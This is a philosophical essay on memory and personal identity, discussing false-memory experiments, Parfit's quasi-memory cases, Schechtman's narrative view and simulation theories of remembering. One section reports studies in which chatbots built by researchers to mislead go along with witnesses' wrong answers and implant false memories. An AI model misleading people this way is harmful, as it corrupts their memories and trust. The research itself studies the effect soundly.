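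In *Memory formation in the absence of experience* (2019), Vetere and colleagues created a memory in mice without any original experience. They stimulated a small cluster in the olfactory system that normally responds to the smell of the chemical acetophenone, together with a pathway involved in either aversion or reward. During this training the mice smelled no acetophenone and received no shock or food. The researchers later offered them real acetophenone at one end of a chamber and a different smell at the other. Mice that had received the aversive stimulation avoided the acetophenone, and mice that had received the rewarding stimulation moved towards it.

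These mice never had an encounter with the smell that matches what they learned. The stimulation led to their later behaviour, but memory requires a causal chain that starts with someone's awareness of an event, and this one did not. The experiment shows that scientists can implant a preference in a brain. Implanting a recollection of having acted would be a much larger achievement, and neither experiment comes close to it.

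### Chatbots and edited pictures

More recently, researchers have used conversation with an AI system to do what the interviewers did in the mall experiments. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and divided them into four groups. One group had no interview, one filled in a survey, one answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and one talked to a chatbot that generated its own replies. Five of the 25 interview questions were misleading. For example, one was worded as if the robbers had come by car, when they had arrived on foot.

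The generative chatbot went along with people's wrong answers and elaborated on them. It misled people on 36.4% of the relevant answers. The people it interviewed formed over three times as many false memories as those who had no interview, and about 1.7 times as many as those who filled in the survey. A week later, they had no fewer false memories and were still more confident in them than the people who had no interview. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a similar effect in *Slip Through the Chat* (2025). Among 180 participants who read an article, those who then discussed it with a misleading chatbot formed more false memories of it than those who read a misleading summary.

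In another experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), two hundred people looked at a set of photographs. They later saw either the same photographs, AI-edited versions, or short AI-generated videos made from the originals or from the edited versions. The videos made from edited photographs had the largest effect. They led to about twice as many false memories as the unedited photographs, and people were about 1.2 times as confident in those false memories.

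In all three experiments the researchers designed the material to mislead, so the results do not show how often people pick up false memories from chatbots in ordinary use. The experiments also tested memories of things people had recently watched or read, not memories of their own actions. A man who falsely remembers the robbers' car did see the robbery and has a suitable memory trace of it, but the detail of the car came from the chatbot. This is the misinformation effect with a new source, and it has little direct bearing on identity, because a witness who is wrong about the car is still the person who saw the robbery. The same methods would bear on identity if researchers used them on people's memories of their own actions.

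### Confidence, detail and real fragments

On average, false memories in these experiments are poorer than true ones. In the Irish study, participants whom the researchers judged to have a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10, against 6.1 for the true events, and were less willing to testify to it. When the researchers revealed that one of the four stories was fake, 85% of all participants identified it, while the other 15% thought it was real and that a true event from their childhood was invented. But Murphy and colleagues point out that many of the true events were stories the family often told, which would have made them clearer and the fake easier to spot.

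An average difference between true and false memories does not help much in judging a single memory. Shaw and Porter reported that the false accounts of crimes in their study had the same kinds of descriptive and sensory detail as accounts of true events. According to *Reasons to doubt the reliability of eyewitness memory*, people who receive misinformation are sometimes more confident in their errors than in what they really saw, and they become more confident as rehearsal makes an error richer and more coherent. *In the DNA Exoneration Cases, Eyewitness Memory Was Not the Problem*, however, argues that witnesses' memory is often reliable the first time someone tests it. These claims are compatible. Confidence may be a good guide to accuracy the day after a robbery but a poor one after months of interviews, and it would be poorer still for a king who had been describing the same battle for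 years.

Observers are not much better than the person who has the memory at telling whether it is false. Murphy and colleagues had 1,006 people read extracts from the interviews about the invented shopping trip and say whether it had really happened. Readers judged the trip real 70% of the time when the speaker claimed to remember it, and 58% of the time when the speaker neither remembered nor believed it. Shaw (2020), in *Do False Memories Look Real?*, showed people videos of the same person recalling a true emotional event and a false one, and found that they struggled to identify the false one. Szojka and colleagues object that reading a short extract is not much like sitting on a jury, where lawyers cross-examine witnesses and warn jurors that the witnesses may be wrong. But cross-examination helps mainly by bringing in other evidence, which is how Williams and Leibniz thought people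 should check a memory.

False memories are hard to recognise partly because they contain real fragments. Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* reports that, on Andrews and Brewin's analysis, none of the people in the Irish study had an *entirely* false memory. Andrews and Brewin took this as a reason to lower the count of false memories. *Still Lost in the Mall* treats it as expected, since memory is reconstructive and people build their reports partly from accurate remnants, general knowledge and guesses. A woman who once got lost in a different shop might carry the fear of that day into her false memory, take the sweets from the researchers' story, and imagine the colour of the old lady's skirt. Like the man with the pond, she could not tell which parts came from a memory trace.

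## Implanted copies of another person's memories

Psychologists implanted false memories in volunteers by telling them about an invented shopping trip, and the mice that learned to avoid acetophenone had never smelled it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) instead imagined implanting a memory of a real experience that someone else had had.

Jane agrees to let surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. When she wakes up, she seems to remember walking across a marble-paved square among pigeons and gulls, and looking over green water at a white church on an island, with a dark thundercloud behind it. She recognizes the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice. She has never been to Italy, but Paul often goes to Venice. She also seems to remember a bolt of lightning forking and striking both the church's bell tower and the red funnel of a passing tug. When she asks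 Paul, he remembers the same bolt, and he has kept the newspaper that reported it.

Parfit called this case Venetian Memories. He thought Jane should not dismiss her apparent memory of the lightning as a delusion, because it is an accurate quasi-memory of how the lightning looked to Paul, and a quasi-memory need not be of one's own experience.

Suppose the surgeons copied nothing and designed a trace themselves, so that Jane wakes up seeming to remember lightning that never struck. Her apparent memory could be as vivid as the copied one, but it would match no real event and come from no one's experience of one, so it would be neither a memory nor a quasi-memory. Even a version of the memory criterion that accepted apparent memories could not imply that she was someone else, since nobody saw that flash. The copied trace is a harder case because it is accurate and comes from Paul's experience.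 If the surgeons never told Jane about the operation, she would also misattribute the copied memory, believing that she had seen what Paul saw.

She could spot some of the copies without help. If she seemed to remember shaving her beard and seeing Paul's face in the mirror, she would know that the memory was not hers. But she might vividly remember hearing a tune and, even knowing about the operation, be unable to tell whether she or Paul had heard it.

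### Normal causes, reliable causes and any cause

Shoemaker had declined to say which causal chains are suitable for quasi-memory. Parfit distinguished three possible answers, which give three versions of the view that personal identity consists in psychological continuity:

- On the narrow version, the continuity must have its normal cause.
- On the wide version, any reliable cause will do.
- On the widest version, any cause will do.

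The narrow version uses "memory" in its ordinary sense. Parfit's example is a climber who was knocked out in a fall. He seems to remember what his companion shouted just beforehand, but only because the companion told him afterwards. Like the man whose friend told him about the fig tree, he has relearned the event and does not remember it.

The wider versions are meant for cases like one Parfit imagined, in which a machine records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and radios the record to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy seems to remember the traveller's whole life. He is the traveller on the two wider versions but not on the narrow one, because memories normally depend on the same brain continuing to exist. Parfit thought it unnecessary to choose between the versions, and he compared the copy's memories to an artificial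 eye that sends the optic nerve the same signals as a natural one. What a person with such an eye has is just as good as seeing, even if somebody insists that it is not really seeing.

*Remembering who you are* (2005), a set of MIT lecture slides, applies the three versions to the case of a scientist who interviews one person (here called Ruth) on Monday and implants matching apparent memories in another (Tom) on Tuesday. The narrow version excludes Tom's memories. The slides treat the scientist as an unreliable cause, which only the widest version allows. But she could be reliable. If she takes careful notes and her equipment always works, Tom's memories depend on what Ruth said, just as Peter's apparent memory of toothache depended on the hypnotist's notes, and the wide version seems to allow them. Ruth would have to be reliable as well, because if she makes up a holiday, Tom will seem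 to remember a holiday that nobody took.

The table shows how the three versions apply to the main cases so far, on the assumption that even the widest version requires the past experience to play some part in causing the apparent memory.

| Apparent memory | Narrow | Wide | Widest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last night's dinner, from one's own trace | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Jane's lightning, from a copy of Paul's trace | Rejects | Accepts, if the copying is reliable | Accepts |
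| Tom's implant, from Ruth's answers | Rejects | Accepts, if Ruth and the scientist are reliable | Accepts |
| George IV's orders, if a general had described giving them | Rejects | Probably rejects | Accepts |
| Wiggins's latch, which his neighbour closed | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Lightning that the surgeons invented | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The king's case is awkward for the widest version of the causal condition, which allows any kind of cause. If a general told the king about giving orders at Waterloo, and the king came to believe that he had given them himself, then the general's experience helped to cause the king's apparent memory. On this version, the king quasi-remembers giving the orders, even though the causal condition was supposed to exclude his case.

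### How many memories would make Jane Paul

Parfit could accept that result because he did not think that one quasi-memory makes anyone the person who had the experience. His criterion counts several kinds of direct psychological connection. A person who remembers yesterday's lunch has one such connection with the person who ate it. Carrying out an earlier intention is another, as is keeping a belief or desire.

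Strong connectedness holds over a day if the number of direct psychological connections is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A person today is the same as a past person if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched.

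Suppose that nearly everyone has at least 2,000 direct connections with who they were the day before, so strong connectedness requires at least 1,000. Suppose also that, the morning after her operation, Jane has 2,000 connections with the Jane of the previous day and 12 with Paul, one for each Venetian memory that he still had when the surgeons copied it. Those 12 are 1.2% of the number she would need to be strongly connected with him.

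The requirement also solves the case of the neighbour at the back door. Under Wiggins's version of the criterion, a man could acquire his neighbour's whole past through one mistaken memory of locking a door. Parfit's version would require a thousand links on the same day, each with a suitable cause.

The surgeons could go on copying until Jane has hundreds of Paul's memories, beliefs and plans. With 999 connections to Paul, she is still Jane. One more makes the woman in the bed strongly connected with Paul as he was yesterday, and through him with the rest of his life. She is still strongly connected with Jane too, because the surgeons have only added to what she had. Paul has gone home with all his memories. The lecture slides ban branching in both directions: no two later people may be continuous with the same earlier person, and no two earlier people with the same later one. The woman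 therefore cannot be Jane or Paul.

| Operation | Connections with Jane | Connections with Paul | Does Paul go home? | Who wakes up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few Venetian memories | 2,000 | 12 | Yes | Jane |
| Just short of the line | 2,000 | 999 | Yes | Jane |
| On the line | 2,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Neither |
| On the line, with just over half of Jane's connections (1,001) erased | 999 | 1,000 | Yes | Neither |
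| The same, with Paul destroyed | 999 | 1,000 | No | Paul |

To turn Jane into Paul, the surgeons would have to erase most of Jane's mind, copy in most of Paul's, and get rid of the original Paul. Even then, the resulting person would be Paul only on the wide and widest versions of the psychological criterion, since surgery is not the normal cause of memories.

The difference between 999 and 1,000 memories matters little. Parfit said that one cannot plausibly define precisely how much connectedness is enough. The count also depends on how one divides up a memory, because the afternoon in Venice might be one memory or, with the gulls, the pigeons and the tug, a dozen. Parfit thought that some questions about identity have no answer. He compared them to asking whether a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with some of its old members is the same club. If no rule settles this,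 people can know everything that happened and still have no answer.

The result for Paul in the third row is harder to accept. He only lay in a scanner, but two later people are now continuous with him, so by the same rule the man who went home is not the man who came in. The slides call this a strange consequence, since whether two people are the same person depends on whether there is a competitor. The same problem arises for Williams's Charles when his brother Robert also wakes up with Guy Fawkes's memories.

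Parfit responded that identity is not what matters. In another of his cases, the machine on Earth fails to destroy the traveller and instead damages his heart, so that he will die within days while his copy lives on Mars for another forty years. Parfit thought this about as good as ordinary survival, even if the copy is someone else, because the copy will love the traveller's wife and finish his book. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* (1999), he kept the claim about what matters but wrote that he would no longer defend the psychological criterion. His response gives a memory theorist little help, because the memory criterion is supposed to settle who did what, and a court trying to find out who robbed the bank still needs to know whether the the accused is the same person as the robber.

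### Schechtman's dilemma

All of this assumes that the surgeons can copy a memory from one person to another without damaging it. Marya Schechtman argued in 1990 that they cannot. Suppose that while Paul was crossing the square he saw his sister at a café table and felt relieved, because they had quarrelled that morning. If the copy keeps all this, Jane seems to remember making up with a sister she does not have, which looks like a delusion. If the surgeons remove everything that depends on being Paul, she is left with an image of a woman in a green coat and a feeling of relief about nothing in particular. Such a fragment is unlikely to preserve whatever makes memory important to identity.

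Schechtman's dilemma, as Klein and Nichols (2012) call it in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, is that any supposed quasi-memory will either be a delusion or presuppose that the person who has it is the person who had the experience. Schechtman thinks that removing the owner's name from the memory does not help, because part of a memory's content is that it is mine.

Parfit anticipated some of this. He granted that Jane's apparent memory might be wrong in one respect, by presenting a child as running towards *her*. But he thought that Jane could drop the belief "this happened to me" and keep the rest of the memory. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and that person is not deluded. Similarly, Jane can conclude that the woman in the café is Paul's sister. To do so, she has to know whose memory it was, which people never have to work out in ordinary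 remembering.

Bernecker (2011), in *Further thoughts on memory*, held instead that a memory presupposes identity only if its content refers to the rememberer. A memory of lightning striking a tower need not refer to anybody, so Paul's memory of it could in principle pass to Jane intact. But Bernecker accepted Schechtman's point that, on his own theory, first-person memories cannot be transferred as quasi-memories, because they would be false of their new owner. Schechtman (2011) had made this point in *Memory and identity*, where she agreed that some memories do not presuppose identity but denied that memory theories rely on those memories.

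This concession is serious because Locke's criterion requires memories of doing a deed, from the position of the person who did it. If Bernecker is right, Jane can receive Paul's memory of the lightning but not his memory of walking across the square.

Schechtman also raised what she called an engineering problem. The brain may store many memories in the same set of connections between cells. If so, surgeons could not copy the memory of one afternoon without copying many others. That would rule out Venetian Memories as Parfit described them, but not a machine that copies the whole brain at once.

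### Patient R.B.

Bernecker thought that Schechtman underestimated the medical evidence. His main example was R.B., the patient who recalled his past without feeling that it was his. Klein and Nichols describe him as a 43-year-old engineer with a master's degree in physics. A car hit him while he was cycling. Afterwards he could recall scenes from his earlier life at will, and other people confirmed that the events had happened. He could picture himself on a beach with his family, or studying with friends in a lounge at MIT, but he said it was like "looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". He said he did not "own" these memories, though he did own the fact that he had a degree from MIT.

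Memories he formed after the accident felt like his own in the usual way. He was not upset about having to learn to walk again, because it felt like learning for the first time. Over about eight months, one old memory after another came to feel like his own again, in no order he could make out.

Klein and Nichols concluded that remembering one's past has two components. One supplies the scene and the other the sense that it is one's own, and in R.B. only the first was working for events before the accident. They thought this answered Schechtman. R.B.'s memories were accurate and he did not doubt them, so they were not delusions. They also argued that the memories did not presuppose identity, since whether he was the same person as the child on the beach remains an open question for philosophers.

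The second part of that answer is weaker than the first. R.B.'s memories came from his own experiences through his own brain, so on most theories they were ordinary memories that didn't feel like his. He is roughly the reverse of Jane, whose memories would feel like hers although they came from Paul. His case shows at most that a memory can lose the feeling of being one's own, which leaves open whether it could keep its content when copied into another person's brain.

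Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, doubts that R.B. shows even the first of these things. R.B. said that recalling MIT felt like imagining it, as if his parents had described their own college days to him. Roache takes this to mean that R.B.'s memories did not feel like memories at all. When he said that the beach scene "was not my memory", he could have been stressing "my", as Klein and Nichols assume, but he could equally have been stressing "memory".

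Comparing R.B.'s memories to imaginings does not explain much by itself, because people often mistake imaginings for memories. Roache cites the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who clearly remembered a bomb falling near the family house in the Second World War and his father fighting the fire with a pump. His brother Michael told him they had both been away at the time. Another brother had described the bombing in a letter, and Sacks had pictured it so vividly that he later took it for something he had seen. Roache suggests that R.B.'s memories may have felt like recent imaginings, which are harder to confuse with memories than old imaginings are.

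She also denies that memory could always work like this. Remembering lets people know about their past without inferring it, which they could not do without a direct way of telling memories from daydreams. So one patient may lack the feeling of remembering for a few months, but a faculty that never produced that feeling would not be memory.

Some of R.B.'s remarks fit Klein and Nichols's interpretation better than Roache allows. He knew he had once been able to walk, but said it "wasn't 'me'" who could, and that the old scenes felt as if they had happened to someone else. These remarks are about whose past it was, but others are about imagining, and his few published comments are not enough to settle what he meant. Roache points out that if Klein and Nichols were right, R.B.'s case would support Parfit's claim that the belief "this happened to me" is separable from the memory itself.

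### "Someone did it, but was it me?"

A man may perfectly remember hearing someone shout and still be wrong in thinking it was John, because the person only looked and sounded like John. On Shoemaker's account of misattribution, he cannot be wrong in this way about who shouted if he has a full and accurate memory of shouting himself. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification.

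In *The Self in Question* (2013), Hamilton illustrates this with a job he had after leaving school, selling suitcases at Barkers, a department store in Kensington. If he came to doubt that he had worked there, he could not sensibly say that he distinctly remembers the suitcases being sold but is not sure that he was the one selling them. But if he were relying on a friend who recalled seeing him behind the counter, and the friend became unsure whom he had seen, Hamilton could reasonably think that somebody was selling suitcases and wonder whether it was him.

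The immunity does not protect anyone from false memories. If his doctors had convinced George IV that he spent the day of the battle in England, he would have had to give up his whole apparent memory of Waterloo. It would not have left him with any reason to think that somebody else gave the orders. (Somebody did, but he would have known that from other people.)

Jane, by contrast, can give up the belief that she saw the lightning and still have good reason to think that somebody saw it. If Venetian Memories are possible, the immunity holds only for people who never receive copies. Hamilton rejects quasi-memory and keeps the immunity, which he regards as the truth behind the memory criterion. On his view, any reason a person's memory gives him to think that someone did a deed is also a reason to think that he did it. Hamilton accepts that memory and identity then presuppose each other but,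 like Wiggins, considers the circle harmless.

Gareth Evans and John McDowell objected that quasi-memory gives no knowledge of the past unless the person who has it is also the person who had the original experience. If Jane takes her apparent memory at face value, she will falsely believe that she saw the lightning. She can conclude that Paul saw it only because she knows about the operation, much as a detective concludes from a footprint that someone crossed a flower bed. Parfit himself said that Jane's quasi-memories can give her knowledge only if she knows roughly what caused them, and that ordinary memory has no such requirement. McDowell also argued that people can understand quasi-memory only by subtracting something from ordinary memory, so it cannot be used to explain what memory presupposes.

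*A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (Roache 2006) replies that a quasi-memory of doing something shows me that somebody did it but leaves open whether I did. In a later summary of her position, Roache accepts McDowell's objection to quasi-memory as Parfit introduced it, but argues that Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters needs only a weaker notion. This rescues Parfit's main conclusion, but it is less help to someone who wants to define identity in terms of memory, because they need a notion that can replace memory in the definition.

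In his 1999 paper answering McDowell, Parfit agreed that people learn what a person is before they learn about quasi-memory, but thought the order of learning irrelevant. He imagined thinkers who have no concept of a person. They know about stones, trees and their own bodies, and they notice that certain thoughts and experiences go with certain bodies, but they think of experiences as occurring without anybody having them. If such thinkers are possible, someone could teach them what a person is using things they already understand. Parfit was also less interested in defining the word "person" than in what persons are. By analogy, statements about France do not mean the same as statements about French people, but there is nothing more to France than people living together in certain ways on a certain territory.

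These thinkers may not be possible, since they would have to plan dinner without thinking of anyone as the cook or as the one who will be hungry. Philosophers also still dispute the immunity. Buford (2009), in *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory*, criticises McDowell by distinguishing two kinds of immunity, and Salje (2024), in *Remember me?*, discusses explanations of why memory is immune.

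### Burge, and the people who split at twenty-one

Tyler Burge argued that memory needs a single continuing subject because thinking and acting take time (summarised in Knowles 2013). In his view, acting on intentions, using what one perceives and drawing inferences all involve thoughts about oneself as "I", which philosophers call *de se* thoughts. To preserve such thoughts, a person needs a memory that keeps the reference to himself correct, which requires the same agent to exist throughout.

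Suppose Paul decides at noon, "I'll ring my mother at six." At six he remembers and picks up the phone, without first having to establish that he was the one who made the decision. If the surgeons had copied the decision into Jane at five o'clock, she would have remembered it as "I'll ring my mother" and rung her own mother instead of Paul's. To ring Paul's mother, she would have to replace "I" with "Paul", and then she would be acting on information about Paul's plans and no longer simply carrying out a decision.

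Shoemaker (2009), in *Careers and quareers*, replied by imagining people who are psychologically just like us, except that each splits in two like an amoeba at twenty-one and only one offshoot is allowed to survive. He called them "Parfit people". If splitting ends the original person, the survivor is someone new, and his apparent memories of childhood are only quasi-memories. But his mental life continues as smoothly as ours does. Shoemaker called the original's career together with the survivor's a "quareer".

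One of the Parfit people might decide at twenty to visit her aunt the following summer, split in the spring, and make the visit in July. Burge would say that the decision can guide the survivor only if it refers to her. Shoemaker answered that it could refer to whoever comes later in the same quareer. He called such attitudes *de se\** and argued that they would do everything for the Parfit people that *de se* attitudes do for us, including letting them rely on earlier reasoning without checking whose it was.

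This is a good reply to the claim that memory must involve the same person, but it does not help with the case of Jane's phone call. The survivor can take over the decision because she also takes over nearly everything else, including the aunt, whereas Jane received only one plan and still has her own mother.

Shoemaker then argued that a memory theorist can answer the charge of circularity without using quasi-memory. A state is a memory partly because of its causes and effects within the life of the person who has it, and that life is a single life partly because states of this kind cause one another. Shoemaker therefore thought that one definition could cover both mental states and the persistence of the people who have them, as a "package deal". This resembles Wiggins's clock, in which each spring regulates the other, but the causes give it more content. If a state must come from giving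 orders to be a memory of giving them, then George IV's picture of Waterloo is not a memory of giving them, because it came from talk.

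## Theories on which inaccurate memories can still count

Most memories probably mix real traces of an experience with later additions. According to Schechtman, nearly all memory researchers now agree that people rebuild the past when they recall it and rarely reproduce an experience exactly. Details can change when the brain first records an event, while the record settles into long-term memory, and each time the person recalls it.

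The changes usually follow a pattern. If a colleague hardly ever misses a faculty meeting, Schechtman might remember her as having been at the one meeting she missed. *Identity-Less Personal Past* (Vanbeveren-Lee, 2025) repeats an example from the philosopher Jordi Fernández, who remembers hunting with his father and pictures the silver buckle on his father's belt. He could not have seen the buckle from where he stood, but he knew the belt and added the buckle to the memory.

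Inaccurate memories are a problem for a memory theory of identity that requires accuracy. Suppose a man of fifty has only one memory from the year he was six, of riding a red bicycle down the hill behind his school, but the bicycle was actually blue. If the wrong colour disqualifies the memory, he has no direct link to the boy on the hill. A chain of overlapping memories won't reconnect them if most of its links contain similar mistakes.

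Causal theorists have therefore relaxed their demands. Vanbeveren-Lee reports that many now let a memory lose content but not gain any. For example, a woman whose parents gave her *Little Women* for her ninth birthday still counts as remembering the gift if she recalls only that it was a book. This rule still excludes Fernández's buckle case, so a newer version of the causal theory also allows additions, provided the event helped cause the memory. This raises the question of how small the event's contribution can be.

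### Remembering as imagining

Kourken Michaelian thinks a remembered event need not contribute anything to the memory of it. On his view, people remember with the same mental system they use to picture what might happen tomorrow or might have happened last week. In Schechtman's summary of his simulation theory, a mental picture of an event is a memory if it comes from an attempt to represent something in one's own past and the system that produced it was working properly. The system works properly if the scenes it produces are usually accurate enough to act on. Michaelian's slogan is "remembering is imagining the past", but because of this reliability condition, not every daydream counts as a memory.

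One argument for the theory is that memory may have evolved to guide action rather than to reproduce the past exactly. Memory is surprisingly bad at exact reproduction, and evolved systems are rarely that bad at their purpose. A picture that fills in what usually happens may also guide action better than an exact record of one event. The other argument is that the same neural pathways are active whether people are remembering, imagining the future or imagining how the past might have gone differently.

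The evidence from the brain is weaker support than it may seem. It shows that remembering and imagining share mechanisms, but they could still have different causes. One printer can print both a holiday photograph and a drawing of a dragon, but only the photograph depends on what was in front of a camera.

Sarah Robins, who wrote *Beyond the Causal Theory?* with Michaelian, thinks that this kind of dependence is needed to tell memory errors apart. A person who misremembers retains a trace of an event but distorts it, while a person who confabulates has no trace of the event they seem to remember. Philosophers who use "confabulation" this way apply it to healthy people as well as to patients like HF.

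A lecturer remembers the meeting at which her department voted to drop her course, and she pictures a colleague in his usual chair by the window, though he was at home with flu. On Robins's distinction, she is misremembering, because she has kept a trace of the vote and added the colleague from habit. On the simulation theory, she is remembering with one detail wrong, as long as filling in details this way is usually accurate. But she would also count as remembering on the simulation theory if she had kept no trace of that meeting and had unknowingly put the scene together from the minutes and from other meetings.

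One participant in the Irish mall experiment came to picture a shopping trip that was wholly invented. If nothing in the picture came from a trace of such a trip, it is a confabulation under Robins's distinction. Its status under the simulation theory is less clear, because the theory requires accuracy in what the system usually produces, not in each scene. The participant was trying to recall her own childhood and relied on what she took to be a relative's account, which is normally a good source. If her system was working properly, the theory's definition seems to count the result as a memory, even though there was no trip. Michaelian could reply that weeks of encouragement to imagine the scene had made the process unreliable. HF's visit to the Kremlin is easier to exclude, since he regularly mistook fiction for fact, and Vanbeveren-Lee explains that the theory depends on people's ability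 to keep track of where their mental pictures come from.

The two approaches disagree most sharply about accurate mental pictures that don't come from a memory trace. In Vanbeveren-Lee's example, a girl's father gives her a piano for her fourth birthday, and she spills her juice on the leather seat of its new chair. She grows up hearing the story and now pictures the scene without effort, down to the colour of the cup. The simulation theory counts this as remembering, but no causal theory would, because she has relearned the event, like the man whose friend told him about the fig tree.

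Fernández takes a position between the two. He thinks a mental image is a memory if images of its kind tend to come from having experienced an event and tend to make people believe that they experienced it. A particular image can then be a memory even if no experience caused it. Vanbeveren-Lee objects that the account depends on how strictly one reads "tend". A strict reading brings Fernández close to the causal theory again, and a loose one makes it hard to say which images he would exclude.

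### Quasi-memory without causes

In her thesis, Vanbeveren-Lee examines whether the simulation theory could rescue neo-Lockean accounts of identity, which define personal identity through memory and other psychological connections. She argues that these accounts have relied on causal theories of memory and will be circular as long as they do. A memory trace connects a woman to her own ninth birthday only if the same person has retained it since the party. This holds whether she remembers the day in detail or only vaguely, recalling *Little Women* or just a book.

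This argument works against ordinary memory, but Shoemaker designed quasi-memory to avoid it by not requiring one person to carry the memory trace from the experience to the recollection. Vanbeveren-Lee accepts this but still thinks the causal version relies on identity. She hasn't shown that a chain must stay within one person to be a chain, but her suspicion is reasonable because it is hard to say which chains are suitable.

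Without the causal condition, a quasi-memory is just an apparent memory that matches something somebody experienced. George IV then quasi-remembers Waterloo, and Wiggins quasi-remembers locking the door. A simulation theorist would need to exclude these cases by requiring a reliable process instead of a causal chain.

However, we cannot use reliability to establish who someone is. A biographer who has spent twenty years reading a general's letters might be able to picture his campaigns from his point of view, and be right nearly every time. On the simulation theory, these pictures are not memories, because she is trying to represent his past and not her own. If she then fell ill and began to take them for her own past, they would still be just as accurate about the general's life. She would be unreliable only in the sense that they were wrong about *her* life, and to say that, we must already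 know that she is not the general.

Vanbeveren-Lee sees that any theory requiring the remembered event to be the rememberer's own experience will presuppose identity. She therefore prefers Michaelian's later, "radical" version, which drops both that requirement and the causal one. To show how it could support an account of identity, she represents everything that might happen to a person as a long block, with a tube running through it that contains the scenes close enough to the actual course of the person's life. The tube includes cycling to the university yesterday but not flying there on a dragon.

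She also puts memories copied from another person outside the tube. This is the right result, but the tube follows the line of events that the person actually experienced, and nobody can draw that line without knowing who experienced which events. The same problem affects her suggestion that people can remember being born, with the help of their parents' stories and some biology, and so count as the same person as the newborn. Suppose a mother has described to her elder daughter both the daughter's own birth and her younger sister's. The daughter can picture both equally well from the baby's position. One of the pictures is a memory of her own birth only because she was that baby.

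Vanbeveren-Lee calls the tube "more metaphorical than systematically explanatory", thinks the theory needs at least a minimal bodily condition, and leaves open whether memory constitutes identity or only tracks it. If memory only tracks identity, Butler and Reid were right to treat it as evidence.

### The story of a life

Schechtman asks how memories contribute to a whole life, so her account does not require each one to be accurate. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she argued that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as continuing stories. They need not tell the story to anyone or even think about it much. It can stay in the background while helping a woman understand why she is on a train, what she owes her brother, and what she is saving for.

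Not every story will do. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, describe two conditions that Schechtman sets:

- The reality constraint: the story must fit the basic facts about the world. It cannot rest on delusions or gross factual errors, or resist correction when the evidence goes against it.
- The articulation constraint: the person must be able to explain parts of the story when the need arises, by saying why he does what he does and feels what he feels.

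Suppose a man living today says that he fought at Waterloo, a battle that took place more than two hundred years ago. If he won't give up the claim when people point out that nobody lives that long, it fails Schechtman's reality constraint and does not help to make him who he is. The rest of his story can still do so, because he may be right that he grew up in Leeds, drove a bus and has two daughters.

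George IV's claim was less absurd, because he was alive in 1815. But several people were at dinner with him when news of the battle arrived, and a story in which he commanded a division in Belgium that Sunday contains a plain factual error. Unlike the causal condition, this test does not depend on how the king came by his belief, so the result is the same whether he invented the story, heard about the battle from Wellington or repeated a joke until he believed it.

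The constraint also answers one of Vanbeveren-Lee's criticisms. She argues that a narrative theory has to accept the inventions of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia that usually results from years of heavy drinking, if the inventions fit the patient's story. This would be a serious fault in a theory that required only coherence, but Schechtman also requires agreement with the facts.

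Strawson worries more generally that the more people retell their lives, the further they risk moving from the truth. This fits a king who has been telling the same battle story for years. Mackenzie and Poltera reply that nobody has access to the past without interpreting it. They believe that accurate memories can be told from falsifying ones, but they do not say how.

### Why the wrong jerseys do not matter

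In her 2024 paper, Schechtman describes a used-car salesman whose manager is telling him off for missing his sales target. He remembers the game in which his winning play gave his home town its first championship, and the memory reminds him that he is more than a poor salesman. Schechtman compares this to drawing on savings, in that the pride is his to use because he made the play.

A man who is proud of helping his team win may picture the team in the wrong jerseys. His memory still succeeds, since his pride never depended on the jerseys. But if his team actually lost, or he had only a trivial part in the win, he has been relying on a false account of his life, and finding out may crush him. The same is true of a retired clerk who falsely "remembers" scoring the cup-winning goal. His memory would misrepresent his life even if he were right about the jerseys, the weather and the score.

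A memory can even be accurate about a period of someone's life without matching any single day of it. For example, a woman remembers a Sunday lunch at her grandmother's, with the radio on, her uncle asleep and rain on the window. She may have combined a dozen Sundays, on none of which all three happened together. The memory is false as a record of one lunch, but it is accurate about how and with whom she spent her childhood Sundays.

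Which details matter depends on what the memory is for. Suppose a man correctly remembers hitting someone outside a pub and feeling ashamed, but thinks the fight happened on Saturday when it was on Friday. The mistake doesn't affect his sense of what he has been like, but it matters a great deal to a jury deciding whether he could have attacked a second man on the Friday. So a memory can be accurate enough for a life story but too inaccurate to establish who did a particular deed, which Locke wanted to establish by appeal to consciousness.

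### Elyn Saks's delusion

Elyn Saks, a professor of law and psychiatry, has schizophrenia. According to Mackenzie and Poltera, her memoir describes a recurring delusion that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. Her friends had to recognise this as a symptom of her illness, not a confession. The reality constraint supports this reading, since no such killings took place.

Mackenzie and Poltera accept that Saks's story needs a reality constraint, but they object to Schechtman's suggestion that we can dismiss the parts of a psychotic person's story that are out of touch with reality. They distinguish *what* Saks believed from the fact *that* she believed it. She did not kill anyone, but she went through periods of believing that she had, and a story of her life that left them out would be inaccurate. While a student at Oxford, she was also a patient in a psychiatric hospital,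 and she wondered which of the two places she belonged in. For years she thought that medication undermined her authentic self. Mackenzie and Poltera think she could form an accurate picture of herself only once she accepted the illness as part of who she was.

Schechtman can accept this amendment without changing the constraint, because "I used to believe that I had killed people" is true. Similarly, George IV's story should leave out the command at Waterloo but include the years in which he said he remembered it. Wiggins's memory of his mistake about the back door is harmless in a life story, although it helped to make him count as his neighbour under the criterion he was criticising.

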